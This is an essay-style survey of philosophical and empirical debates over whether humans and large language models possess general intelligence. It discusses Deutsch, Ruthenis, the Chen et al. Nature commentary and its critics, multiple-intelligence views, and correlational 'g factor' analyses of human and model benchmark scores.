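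The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand something that humans never could, just as humans understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. Deutsch thinks the hardware argument rules this out, but that argument shows at most that people could carry out the computations in an alien's head. As the philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980, a person could follow the rules of a program that converses in Chinese without understanding Chinese. People might likewise run an alien's thoughts on paper without understanding them.

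Deutsch recognizes that running a program is different from having the knowledge to write it. When Pinker objected that a universal machine would be useless for most practical purposes without a great deal more, Deutsch agreed and said, in Walker's transcript, that the main thing missing would be knowledge. He told Patel that apes could probably have a fully human intellect if someone could install the program in their brains. In his view, Turing-complete hardware is common, and humans are special because they can create new explanations.

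He gave Pinker a good reason to value this ability. In 1900 nobody could have known that the properties of the uranium atom offered a way to produce large amounts of electricity. A machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power, however well it understood steam engines. Deutsch expects every restricted list of topics to lead eventually to a dead end like this. A universal explainer would still have to wait for the results of experiments. Earlier in the conversation, Deutsch had agreed with Pinker that knowledge takes time to collect, since a doctor has to run a trial to find out whether a treatment works.

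The argument explains why an unrestricted mind would be useful, but it doesn't show that humans have one. There could be something like uranium that no human will ever think of, and by definition nobody could name it.

Between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, at which people have trouble adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether they could all learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, except for people with serious brain defects, and he thought a quarter of the population was far too many to have such defects. He argued that reading official forms belongs to a particular culture, and that these people would have to learn much of that culture first. He compared them with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to do the work.

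Patel answered that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that something less flexible than culture is involved. Deutsch replied that researchers can't control for everything, and that parents might, for example, respond unconsciously to some trait the twins share.

Deutsch may be right that people give up on learning much sooner than they have to. But he counts people who learn quantum computing as evidence that humans are universal, and attributes any failure to learn it to a lack of motivation, culture or brain damage. By his own standard this is a poor explanation, because he can vary it to fit any result. It would become testable if he said how much teaching, over how many years, should be enough.

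### How Ruthenis knows that humans are general

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI safety, defends a similar view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He thinks that people can imagine and reason about any mathematical object, and that they deal with complicated things by grouping the parts into simpler wholes, such as treating a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. The wholes follow different rules from their parts. A ball doesn't behave like the particles that make it up, and someone can know grammar without knowing how stories work, yet people master the rules at each level. Ruthenis concludes that humans can understand anything if everything in the world has a mathematical description. Some systems may be too big to fit in a person's head, but he calls this a limit of quantity, which people can ease with pen and paper.

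In a discussion of the essay on the web forum LessWrong, another user asked Ruthenis how he knew that humans are generally intelligent, and whether he was looking into his own mind and assuming that other people's were similar. Ruthenis answered that he more or less was. He added that the human "mental vocabulary" seems to be Turing-complete, so people should be able to model anything that anyone can model, and that nobody has yet found anything they can't. He also argued that if there were only many specialised kinds of intelligence and no general one, he would expect octopuses to do things that helped them but that people couldn't make sense of at all. Instead, he said, people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing and why it succeeds.

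Introspection is the weakest of these grounds, since someone with a narrow mind could also feel that nothing was beyond them. The argument from mental vocabulary has the same problem as the argument about a person with paper, because people might be able to represent anything and still be unable to find the right representation. The failure to find anything humans can't model would be better evidence if people were good at noticing such things, but the blind-spot argument gives some reason to doubt that they are.

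The argument from animals is more interesting because it could have turned out differently: people might have found animals completely baffling. Humans are poor at echolocation compared with bats, but they worked out how bats do it, while bats have not come to understand human abilities in the same way. This is good evidence that humans have a wider range than other animals. But as another participant in the discussion pointed out, being smarter than an octopus doesn't put humans at the top of the scale, just as predicting every beetle wouldn't put a mouse there.

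The user who had questioned Ruthenis agreed that humans are generally intelligent but would have used science as the main evidence, because people evolved without it and still learned to do it. This user considered the theory and the introspection minor evidence by comparison. Science is better evidence than either because other people can check it. An explanation of why the planets move, unlike a feeling of understanding, makes predictions that can fail.

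The same user proposed testing an AI by removing every mention of some scientific field from its training data, showing it the problems that originally led people to create the field, and seeing whether it invents the field again. Ruthenis saw a problem with tests like this. A small discovery might only require combining existing ideas, while most humans could not make a big one, even though he believes that nearly all humans are generally intelligent. Founding a scientific field is direct evidence of generality only for the very few people who have done it. For everyone else, the evidence is that they could learn the field once somebody had founded it.

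### Whether mathematics can model a mind

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the assumption that Hassabis and Deutsch share, that a brain is a kind of computer. They argue that AGI is impossible, in four steps:

1. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
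3. Mathematics can describe complex systems only partly and approximately.
4. So no computer will reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith support the third step with ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Across many players, money grows by 5% per round on average. But over many rounds, a single player wins and loses about equally often, and a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9. If each player starts with $100, the typical player has about 52 cents after 100 rounds, while the average is about $13,150 because a few lucky players hold nearly all the money.

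Machine learning relies on the assumption that a system will be used in situations that resemble its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations that no past data represent, and that good results on old data therefore don't guarantee good results in new situations.

They also respond to a principle that Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that nobody will ever have the equations for such a simulation or be able to measure the exact starting state it would need, which involves about 10^26 interacting particles. They are materialists and don't claim that the mind contains anything beyond physics.

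If Landgrebe and Smith are right, machines won't match people, but people might still be general. They say that brains can respond well to situations they haven't been prepared for, and they define intelligence as this ability. A person could also still follow Turing's rules on paper, whatever else brains do. But their argument does contradict Ruthenis's claim that people can model anything, since they think people will never produce mathematics that fully describes a complex system.

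Landgrebe and Smith's case against machines is incomplete, however. They show that copying a brain particle by particle is hopeless, but a machine may not need to copy a brain, just as an aircraft flies without copying a bird. And if changing surroundings defeated every system that learns from the past, they would defeat brains too, since brains also learn from the past, partly through evolution. Brains cope with such changes, and Landgrebe and Smith do not explain why a machine couldn't cope by the same means.

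### Brains and cultures

Hassabis's best evidence was what people have invented, but no single person invented science or the 747. An airliner depends on metallurgy, aerodynamics, electronics and centuries of mathematics, and no one who works on it understands all of it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to culture, through which useful discoveries accumulate over many generations.

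One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861 and ran out of food on the way back, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers tried to live on nardoo, a local fern that the Yandruwandha prepared to make it safe to eat. They apparently left out some of the steps, and grew weaker even though they were eating plenty. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

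Burke and Wills had human brains and strong motivation, but they could not work out in a few weeks what the local people had learned over generations. This counts heavily against the idea that a single person can solve any problem by thinking about it. Deutsch might answer that a few weeks is not long enough, but a starving person has no more time than that.

People's dependence on culture counts much less against the idea that they can *learn* almost anything, because culture can only build up in brains that are able to absorb it. Chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn to talk or do algebra, whereas a human baby can learn the language, tools and customs of any society it grows up in. When Deutsch's relatives were forced to move to a very foreign country, they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. So each person can learn a very wide range of things, even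 though they learn most of what they know from others.

A person can learn any one of a great many things, but not all of them. A child might become a surgeon, a violinist or an aircraft engineer. If each career takes ten years to master, a person could master only five of the thousands available in a working life of fifty years.

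## The view that humans set the standard and machines should be judged like people

Each person can master only a few careers, but hardly anyone concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that machines should be judged the same way, and conclude that the large language models of early 2026 already had general intelligence. Chen is a philosopher, and his co-authors, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, work between them on machine learning, linguistics and data science.

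### The argument from equal treatment

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Such a system needs breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning that it performs well in each. They set no threshold for either, because they think any exact one would be arbitrary, and rely on clear cases instead. A human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however fast it multiplies. The argument then runs as follows:

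1. Humans are the clearest example of general intelligence.
2. People attribute general intelligence to one another on the basis of behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. The same kind of evidence should count equally for a machine.
4. Current language models provide at least as much of this evidence as an individual human does.
5. So if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

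Chen states the conclusion conditionally in an article by Erika Johnson of their university: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

The second and third steps rely on inference to the best explanation. Someone who watches a stranger follow a complicated story, answer questions about it and suggest a better ending will conclude that the stranger can think, because nothing else explains the behaviour as well.

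Much of the case consists of removing requirements that people would also fail. General intelligence does not require perfection, since even experts make mistakes in their own fields, or universal mastery, since no individual can do every cognitive task. It also does not require a human-like design, since the brain is only one possible way to build a mind, or superintelligence, which Chen thinks people often confuse with AGI.

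Chen and colleagues sort the positive evidence into three tiers, and hold that current models have reached the first two.

| Tier | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal olympiad results, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries |

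Chen and colleagues do not require a machine to make a revolutionary discovery, because few people ever make one. They also point out that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models have provided. Most people, for example, don't win olympiad medals.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar case in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared that year's models with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable but still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Earlier AI systems did one task, or several that engineers had chosen in advance. A language model can also attempt a task that a user has just described or shown it with a few examples, so its range extends to whatever people can put into words. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that this range makes it general, even if it makes many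 mistakes.

### The look-up table and the imitation fruit

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks the argument's opening definition is wrong. In a comment on Daily Nous, he revived an old counterexample, a look-up table that lists every conversation anyone could have by keyboard and gives a suitable next reply for each. A machine could handle any task that consists of typed questions and answers just by finding the right line in this table, but nobody would call the machine intelligent, only the people who wrote the table.

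Such a table could never exist. If just 20 words could sensibly come next at each point, a 200-word conversation could go 20^200, or about 10^260, different ways, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because his point is about the concept of intelligence. If something unintelligent could produce the right output, then intelligence can't simply consist of producing it.

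He is probably right, in which case doing almost all human cognitive tasks does not *define* general intelligence, though it may still be good evidence of it. When we infer intelligence as the best explanation of that performance, we only have to compare it with explanations that could be true, and a look-up table too large to exist is not one of them. Language models are not look-up tables, because a trillion numbers cannot store 10^260 replies. A model of that size has to work out nearly everything it writes. Maudlin later remarked that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output can fit inside the universe. But this assumes that they are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

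Maudlin's other, stronger objection is that how well behaviour supports a conclusion about thought depends on where the behaviour came from. A shopper who glances at an apple in a grocery store can safely assume that it grew on a tree, but the glance is much weaker evidence if the shopper knows that many people have long been making imitation apples and that the store may stock them. Similarly, when a person answers a hard question well, everything else we know about people suggests that they thought about it. The same answer would be weaker evidence if the person had a phone. Maudlin would more readily trust the behaviour of a silicon-based alien, which would presumably have evolved, than that of a system built by a large team of engineers. He therefore rejects the charge of bias, since it is good reasoning to consider an answer's origin.

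Some invented numbers illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine is generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent machine would pass a test 90% of the time. If a machine without general intelligence would pass only 10% of the time, a pass should raise the observer's confidence to 90%. But if engineers have prepared the machine so well for this kind of test that it would pass 60% of the time even without general intelligence, a pass should raise the observer's confidence only to 60%.

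Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no single test is definitive, but say that evidence accumulates. It does if the tests are independent, and three passes of the weaker kind would then raise the observer's confidence to 77%. But if the same preparation helps with all three tests, the later passes add very little evidence.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, considers it circular to treat a language model's humanlike text as a sign of thought, because engineers designed the models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede part of this. They write that when a person passes a well-designed law or medical exam, we assume the person can also do many related tasks, whereas developers often tune a model narrowly to the types of question on the exam.

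So even if people and machines should meet the same standard, the same score may be weaker evidence for a machine than for a person. One remedy is to test machines directly for the related abilities that people take for granted in one another, using tasks nobody could have prepared them for. Chen and colleagues could accept this without giving up their principle. Maudlin would want more. When another commenter asked whether outstanding results alone could ever convince him, he answered, "No, of course not." He wants to know that a machine works in a way appropriately similar to how people work, though he says nobody yet understands how people do it.

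### Similar answers from different processes

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that very different processes can lead to the same behaviour. In one of their examples, a 1964 experiment, Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from photographs that didn't. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but this does not show that they could reason flexibly about people or do anything else with what they had learned.

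In a more recent study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a confident verdict, even when the material flagged the uncertainty.

Both examples show that a narrow test can hide a large difference, but further tests of behaviour can reveal it. Giving a pigeon other tasks shows the limits of what it has learned, and the researchers discovered the models' overconfidence by comparing how models and people responded to weak evidence. The examples therefore support testing widely, which the requirement of breadth already implies, but they do not show that behaviour is the wrong thing to test.

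Chen and colleagues could add that people are often overconfident too. They respond similarly to complaints about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as facts, by pointing to people's false memories and cognitive biases. Elisa Freschi replied on Daily Nous that models make completely different kinds of mistakes from people. But this difference only shows that a model's intelligence is unlike a human's. The mistakes would count against its generality if they made it fail at a large share of tasks.

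Marcus and his co-authors also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, a term they say originally meant flexible and robust competence in unfamiliar situations, not success on fixed sets of tests. They think a generally intelligent machine would have had larger economic effects, and cite Daron Acemoglu's 2025 estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Chen and colleagues regard profitability as something general intelligence might produce, not as part of its definition. The demand for competence in unfamiliar situations is a stronger objection, but it has to apply to people too, and Burke and Wills did not meet it.

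Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, sees a different asymmetry. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, so intelligence is the only explanation we have for it. The behaviour of language models already has another explanation, since engineers know that they work by statistically predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vannacci concludes that establishing AGI would require evidence of cognitive behaviour that a system's known mechanism could not fully explain.

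No machine could meet this condition, because a machine's behaviour always comes from its mechanism. Brains might not meet it for much longer either. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a person says in terms of neurons, they would have shown how that person's intelligence works, and the person would still be intelligent.

"Predicting the next token" also describes what a model does without explaining how it does it so well. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that researchers have found circuits inside the models that support multi-step symbolic reasoning, along with failures that show how the models differ from people. A model can therefore reason in some ways but do it differently from a human.

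Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, doubts that evidence about performance could settle whether AI has such intelligence. He compares AI to stage magic, where sleight of hand can only simulate real magic, however convincing the show, because it is the wrong kind of method. He argues that computers likewise respond only to the physical form of words and not to their meaning. But brain cells also respond to physical signals, and a commenter on Feser's blog asked how people could learn what words mean if they, too, have access only to sounds, marks and other people's behaviour. Without an answer to that question, the analogy assumes rather than shows that computation is the wrong kind of method for thinking.

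Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call such objections "prescriptive", because they require a machine to be built in a particular way as well as to pass the test. They think that if passing a test is not enough, critics should improve the test. This is good advice about anything a better test could reveal, but Maudlin's table would pass any typed test.

### Which human traits intelligence needs

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they dismiss the demand that it have a body as "an anthropocentric bias". Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found this puzzling, because if human abilities set the standard, it seems fair to include the ability to control a body.

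Chen and colleagues answer the demand for a body with examples. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence, although he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They add that humans can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, and nobody thinks less of human intelligence for that. Story grants that the alien might be intelligent, but argues that it would still fail the opening definition because it lacks a core ability that humans have.

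Feser objects that Chen and colleagues never explain what "cognitive" means in "cognitive tasks", and that the word often just means "requiring intelligence", which would make their definition circular. If cognitive tasks include everything that human brains do, they include catching a ball and threading a needle, which a language model with no robot attached cannot do. If they include only tasks that require intelligence, Chen and colleagues need a way to identify those tasks that doesn't depend on what language models are good at.

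Hawking is also a weaker example than he seems, because he had full use of his body throughout his childhood. His case shows that a person can remain intelligent after losing the ability to move, but not that a mind could become intelligent without ever having had it. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* describes how infants begin to learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, which later ground their abstract reasoning. Humans may well become intelligent this way, but it is not necessarily the only way.

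Learning from text does have drawbacks. In the discussion on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter said law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes leave reasons, such as their views on social policy, out of their written opinions, so a model can't learn those reasons directly from the opinions. Another participant replied that this makes the models ignorant, not unintelligent. That seems right, since a brilliant person who knew courts only from published opinions would make the same mistake, although that person could decide to go and talk to some judges.

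Chen and colleagues grant that language models do not form independent goals, and compare them to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner objected on Daily Nous that a general intelligence plausibly has to form new goals in response to new situations. A participant on Leiter Reports added that in an open-ended situation nobody has specified a task, so a system that can't decide what is worth doing depends on its user for part of its generality. But an employee who only ever followed instructions could still be very capable, so a lack of initiative seems to narrow an intelligence without eliminating it.

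These disputes call for a principled way to separate what intelligence requires from what humans merely happen to have. Bakshi (2026), who works at a law firm in New Delhi, proposes one in *What General Intelligence Requires*. Bakshi accepts that humans are a sample of one, and so counts a property as a requirement only if a system without it would fall short of general intelligence in some significant class of domains. At least two independent lines of evidence from AI research, anthropology, law and economics must also support the requirement.

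Bakshi arrives at 23 requirements and examines six in detail. One is symbol grounding, which requires a system's symbols to connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols. On this view, progress on one requirement does not carry over to the others, so high scores on existing tests cannot establish general intelligence.

This method is difficult to apply to a sample of one. Showing that every general intelligence needs a property requires knowing how minds without it would perform, and there are no such minds to study unless language models count. Some of Bakshi's evidence also seems to concern the requirements for taking part in human institutions rather than those for general intelligence. For example, an agent whose symbols had no connection to the world could not be a witness or sign a contract. Bakshi also makes five predictions that results on specific families of tests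 could refute, so the theory still depends on behavioural evidence.

### If humans are not general either

The argument of Chen and colleagues depends on the undefended assumption that humans have general intelligence. In a passage that Easwaran quotes on Daily Nous, they say they assume this "as we think Turing would have done". They call the view that nobody has general intelligence coherent and interesting, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Easwaran is not convinced that Turing would have made the same assumption, since Turing's 1950 paper asks whether machines can *think* and uses the word "intelligence" only once after the title. Their reason for setting the opposing view aside is also odd, because LeCun and Hassabis had just argued about that view publicly.

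A reader who agrees with LeCun can accept the demand for equal treatment and conclude that neither humans nor language models are general. The case for the models consists of a comparison with humans, so if humans are specialised, matching them is no evidence of generality. This conclusion does not strictly follow, because the claim "if humans are general, so are the models" leaves open whether the models are general if humans aren't.

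Hassabis rejects the conditional, since he considers humans general but not the AI systems of early 2026. His position is consistent if people's generality lies in what they can *learn*, because most of the evidence in the three tiers concerns what a system can already do.

Chen and colleagues consider the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. The two may be equally good at chess, but if both had to learn a new game by next month, the faster learner would be the better choice. A participant on Leiter Reports had a similar worry about resources and suggested comparing a machine with a human who uses the same amount of energy and space. Otherwise, the participant wrote, it is like firing a projectile from a huge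 cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and claiming to have achieved flight.

Anyone who calls people general and language models narrow has to name a requirement that people meet and the models don't. Perfect reliability fails, because people don't have it. Learning new work over months and years is a better candidate, and researchers can test it in both. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasise that models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. That ability meets the requirement only in part, because learning a trade over several years and remembering it afterwards takes more.

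## The view that general intelligence is not one thing

LeCun, Hassabis and Chen disagree about who has general intelligence, but they all treat it as a single property that an agent could have or lack. Several philosophers, archaeologists and AI researchers reject that assumption and think people use the word "intelligence" for many separate abilities. If so, asking whether a person or a machine is more intelligent is like asking which of two countries is better at sport. The answer depends on which sports count and how much weight each one gets.

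### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) build on work by Susan Schneider to argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence. This model places every intelligent being on one scale, with narrow AI at the bottom, humans and AGI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion" often rely on such a scale, since intelligence can grow exponentially only if it can be measured with a number.

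To construct the scale, someone has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each kind counts, score every agent and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every way of doing this is arbitrary. Suppose a person scores 90 on social tasks and 20 on calculation, while a machine scores 30 and 100. If both kinds of task count equally, the machine has the higher average, 65 to 55. If social tasks count double, the person does, by about 67 to 53. A realistic list would contain far more kinds of task, which would allow far more ways to set the weights.

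Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it unprincipled to choose the weights that suit humans, because apes presumably have general intelligence too and could just as well be the standard. A single scale would also make sense if one underlying capacity produced performance on every kind of task, but they doubt that such a capacity exists. Recognising objects in a cluttered room, for example, takes very complex processing but has no obvious connection with solving verbal puzzles.

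They propose treating intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An intelligence is more general if it covers a broader range of goals and environments. This definition resembles Legg and Hutter's but does not produce a single score. It also sets no threshold for generality, so "Are humans general?" has no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies which goals and environments count and how broad the range must be.

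Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that humans succeed in very few environments, since almost any human plan would quickly fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. This example is weaker than the others because an unprotected person dies in the deep sea from the limits of the human body rather than a lack of intelligence, and people have used their intelligence to build submarines.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A high IQ score or a pass in a law exam is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. A machine's failures are also harder to interpret. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a human to notice, which critics take as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare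 such errors to optical illusions, which people don't regard as evidence against their own intelligence.

Some agents can be clearly more general than others, even if the argument about weights shows that many pairs have no definite order. An agent that beats another at every task ranks higher whatever the weights are, and one that beats it at nearly every task ranks higher under most weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

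### An archipelago of experts

In 2025 David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell proposed a more demanding view of intelligence as doing "more with less", which means using a few general ideas to solve many problems by analogy. Their main example is the inverse-square law, which describes gravity, electric forces and the spread of sound. They contrasted this with a vast collection of calculators that each do one job. Kilov replies in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) that most human thinking is closer to the collection of calculators.

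Part of the evidence comes from an experiment on analogy. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they combine at full strength only where they meet.

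Before they saw this problem, participants read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would explode under a large force but not a small one, so he split his army into small groups that converged on the fortress along different roads. In one version of the experiment, participants memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, then received the tumour problem with no hint that the stories might help. Kilov reports that only 3 of 15 found the converging-rays solution, and perhaps only one of those three had noticed the connection to the story. In another version, all the participants who were told to use the story solved the problem.

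Fifteen people is a small sample, but the pattern held up. Pedone (2001) summarises the typical results of this research as follows:

| Condition | Share who found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | About 10% |
| Story, no hint | About 30% |
| Story, then a hint to use it | About 80% in total |

Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later repeated the 1980 experiment and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

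Most people could therefore use the analogy once someone pointed it out, but few noticed it unprompted. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics or programming often use one worked example as a guide to the next, but that such transfer is much less common between fields that look different.

Noticing an analogy isn't always enough to solve a problem, either. Novick and Holyoak (1991) taught students to solve a problem about arranging garden plants, then gave them problems about marching bands and packaged cookies that needed the same arithmetic. For example, a band that has one member left over when it lines up in rows of four or six could have 13 members, because 12 is the smallest number divisible by both. According to Kilov, only 50–68% of the students succeeded even when they knew exactly which numbers in the two problems corresponded.

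Experts have similar limits. Kilov cites studies in which radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and surgeons' years of practice did not predict their performance on a surgical simulator. Chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering a position when the pieces are placed at random. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, better players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones.

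Kilov suggests that some great scientists, who might seem to be exceptions, were simply lucky. He writes that if ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times, about ten will get fifteen or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which makes it even easier to explain a long record of success by luck, but the calculation doesn't show that scientific discoveries are like coin tosses.

Kilov concludes that human intelligence consists mostly of separate skills, each of which works well in one area and poorly outside it. He argues that if people count this as intelligence in themselves, they must also count it in machines to be consistent. A system of millions of specialised modules, such as one for eye disease and another for legal documents, would then have general intelligence even if no common principle connected them. He calls such a system an archipelago of experts.

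There is good evidence that people transfer less skill between fields than they tend to think. But it mostly concerns skills people have already learned, and is weak evidence about their ability to learn new ones. A radiologist who is no better than anyone else at finding Waldo could still take up bridge or learn Mandarin, whereas a fixed set of modules could not add a module for a new kind of problem. A modular system would also need a way to choose which module handles each problem. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed at a very similar step, since they had the right idea in memory but did not realise it applied.

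Kilov grants that people sometimes carry an idea from one field to another. Such cases may be rare but still matter a great deal if they are how people start new sciences.

### Intelligence in the eye of the beholder

Others doubt that intelligence exists independently of the people who look for it. In the *Aeon* essay *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam call it "a hominin-shaped heuristic", meaning a shortcut that evolved in human ancestors for recognising valuable traits in one another. For example, ancestors who lived among leopards benefited from noticing which members of their group had worked out how to deal with the animals, and from copying or befriending those members. The valuable traits included planning, communication and toolmaking, which appeared at different times in human evolution.

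In people these traits usually occur together, but Desmond and Haslam argue against inferring one trait from another in other animals or machines. California ground squirrels disguise their scent by chewing shed rattlesnake skin and rubbing it on their fur, which looks clever, but they also freeze in front of cars.

They argue that people see intelligence when someone or something solves a problem in an unexpected way. This would explain why people stop regarding chess as a sign of intelligence once they are used to machines playing it well. They also compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but appears only to an observer in the right place, and conclude that the search for AGI "misses the point".

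The essay plausibly explains why people's standards for machines keep changing, but the evolutionary story does not show that intelligence depends on an observer. People also evolved to notice leopards, and leopards exist whether or not anyone notices them. Surprise can't be the whole explanation either, because a friend who reliably solves hard problems stops being surprising but seems no less intelligent.

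*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) makes the related argument that intelligence is a "thick" concept, like health, because calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and approves of it. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having. For example, OpenAI's definition favours paid work, and Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks.

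Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also find that talk of AGI tends to assume an individual who is good at everything, though few people are. They name the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an exception, because he also compares machines with the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. Most AI benchmarks similarly test one system working alone. The researchers think a field that aimed for collective intelligence would plausibly have built very different systems.

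This is a fair criticism of any definition that presents its list of tasks as neutral. But once people have agreed on a set of tasks, how many of them a person or a machine can do is a matter of fact. Similarly, people need values to decide that health matters and what it includes, but whether a patient has a broken leg doesn't depend on those values.

### Why test scores correlate

The strongest reply to all these writers is Spearman's finding that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, which would not happen if the abilities were unrelated. David Krakauer, one of the three researchers whom Kilov criticises, reviews the evidence in a later paper, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). He writes that a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores. Separately designed sets of tests also produce almost the same g factor, with correlations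 above 0.95, and g predicts people's education, health and performance at work.

This is a problem for Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. They could say that standard tests leave out many of the skills Gardner had in mind, but the evidence is against the claim for the skills that psychologists do test.

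A single general ability is only one possible explanation for the correlations. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible without ruling out other causes. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative explanation in 1916. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, unrelated processes, and chance determines which of them work well in each person. If each test uses 500 of these processes, chosen at random, any two tests will share about 250, and people's scores on the two will correlate at about 0.5. Across ten such tests, one component would account for about 55% of the differences in scores. That is well within the range for real tests, even though this imaginary mind has no general ability.

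Another explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities help one another to develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument.

A defender of general intelligence could answer that a set of processes is general enough if every task draws on it. That may be right, but general intelligence would then depend on how much different tasks have in common.

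### A common factor in AI models

Krakauer then looked for a similar factor in language models, treating each model as a test-taker. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and one component accounted for 90% of the differences in scores.

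That is much stronger than the human g factor, but the comparison is misleading. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models tend to be better at everything. A psychologist who gave the same tests to people aged four to forty would find a very strong common factor for much the same reason. Krakauer therefore also removed the average improvement over time and separately compared models from the same period.

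| Models compared on the five benchmarks | Number of models | Share that one component explains |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same models, with improvement over time removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 77% as a sign that AI companies stopped building models the same way and began to specialise, for instance in step-by-step reasoning or tool use. He had complete scores for only four models released after that, on a smaller set of four benchmarks. Their common component explained 64%, and a second factor seemed to appear, but he acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it.

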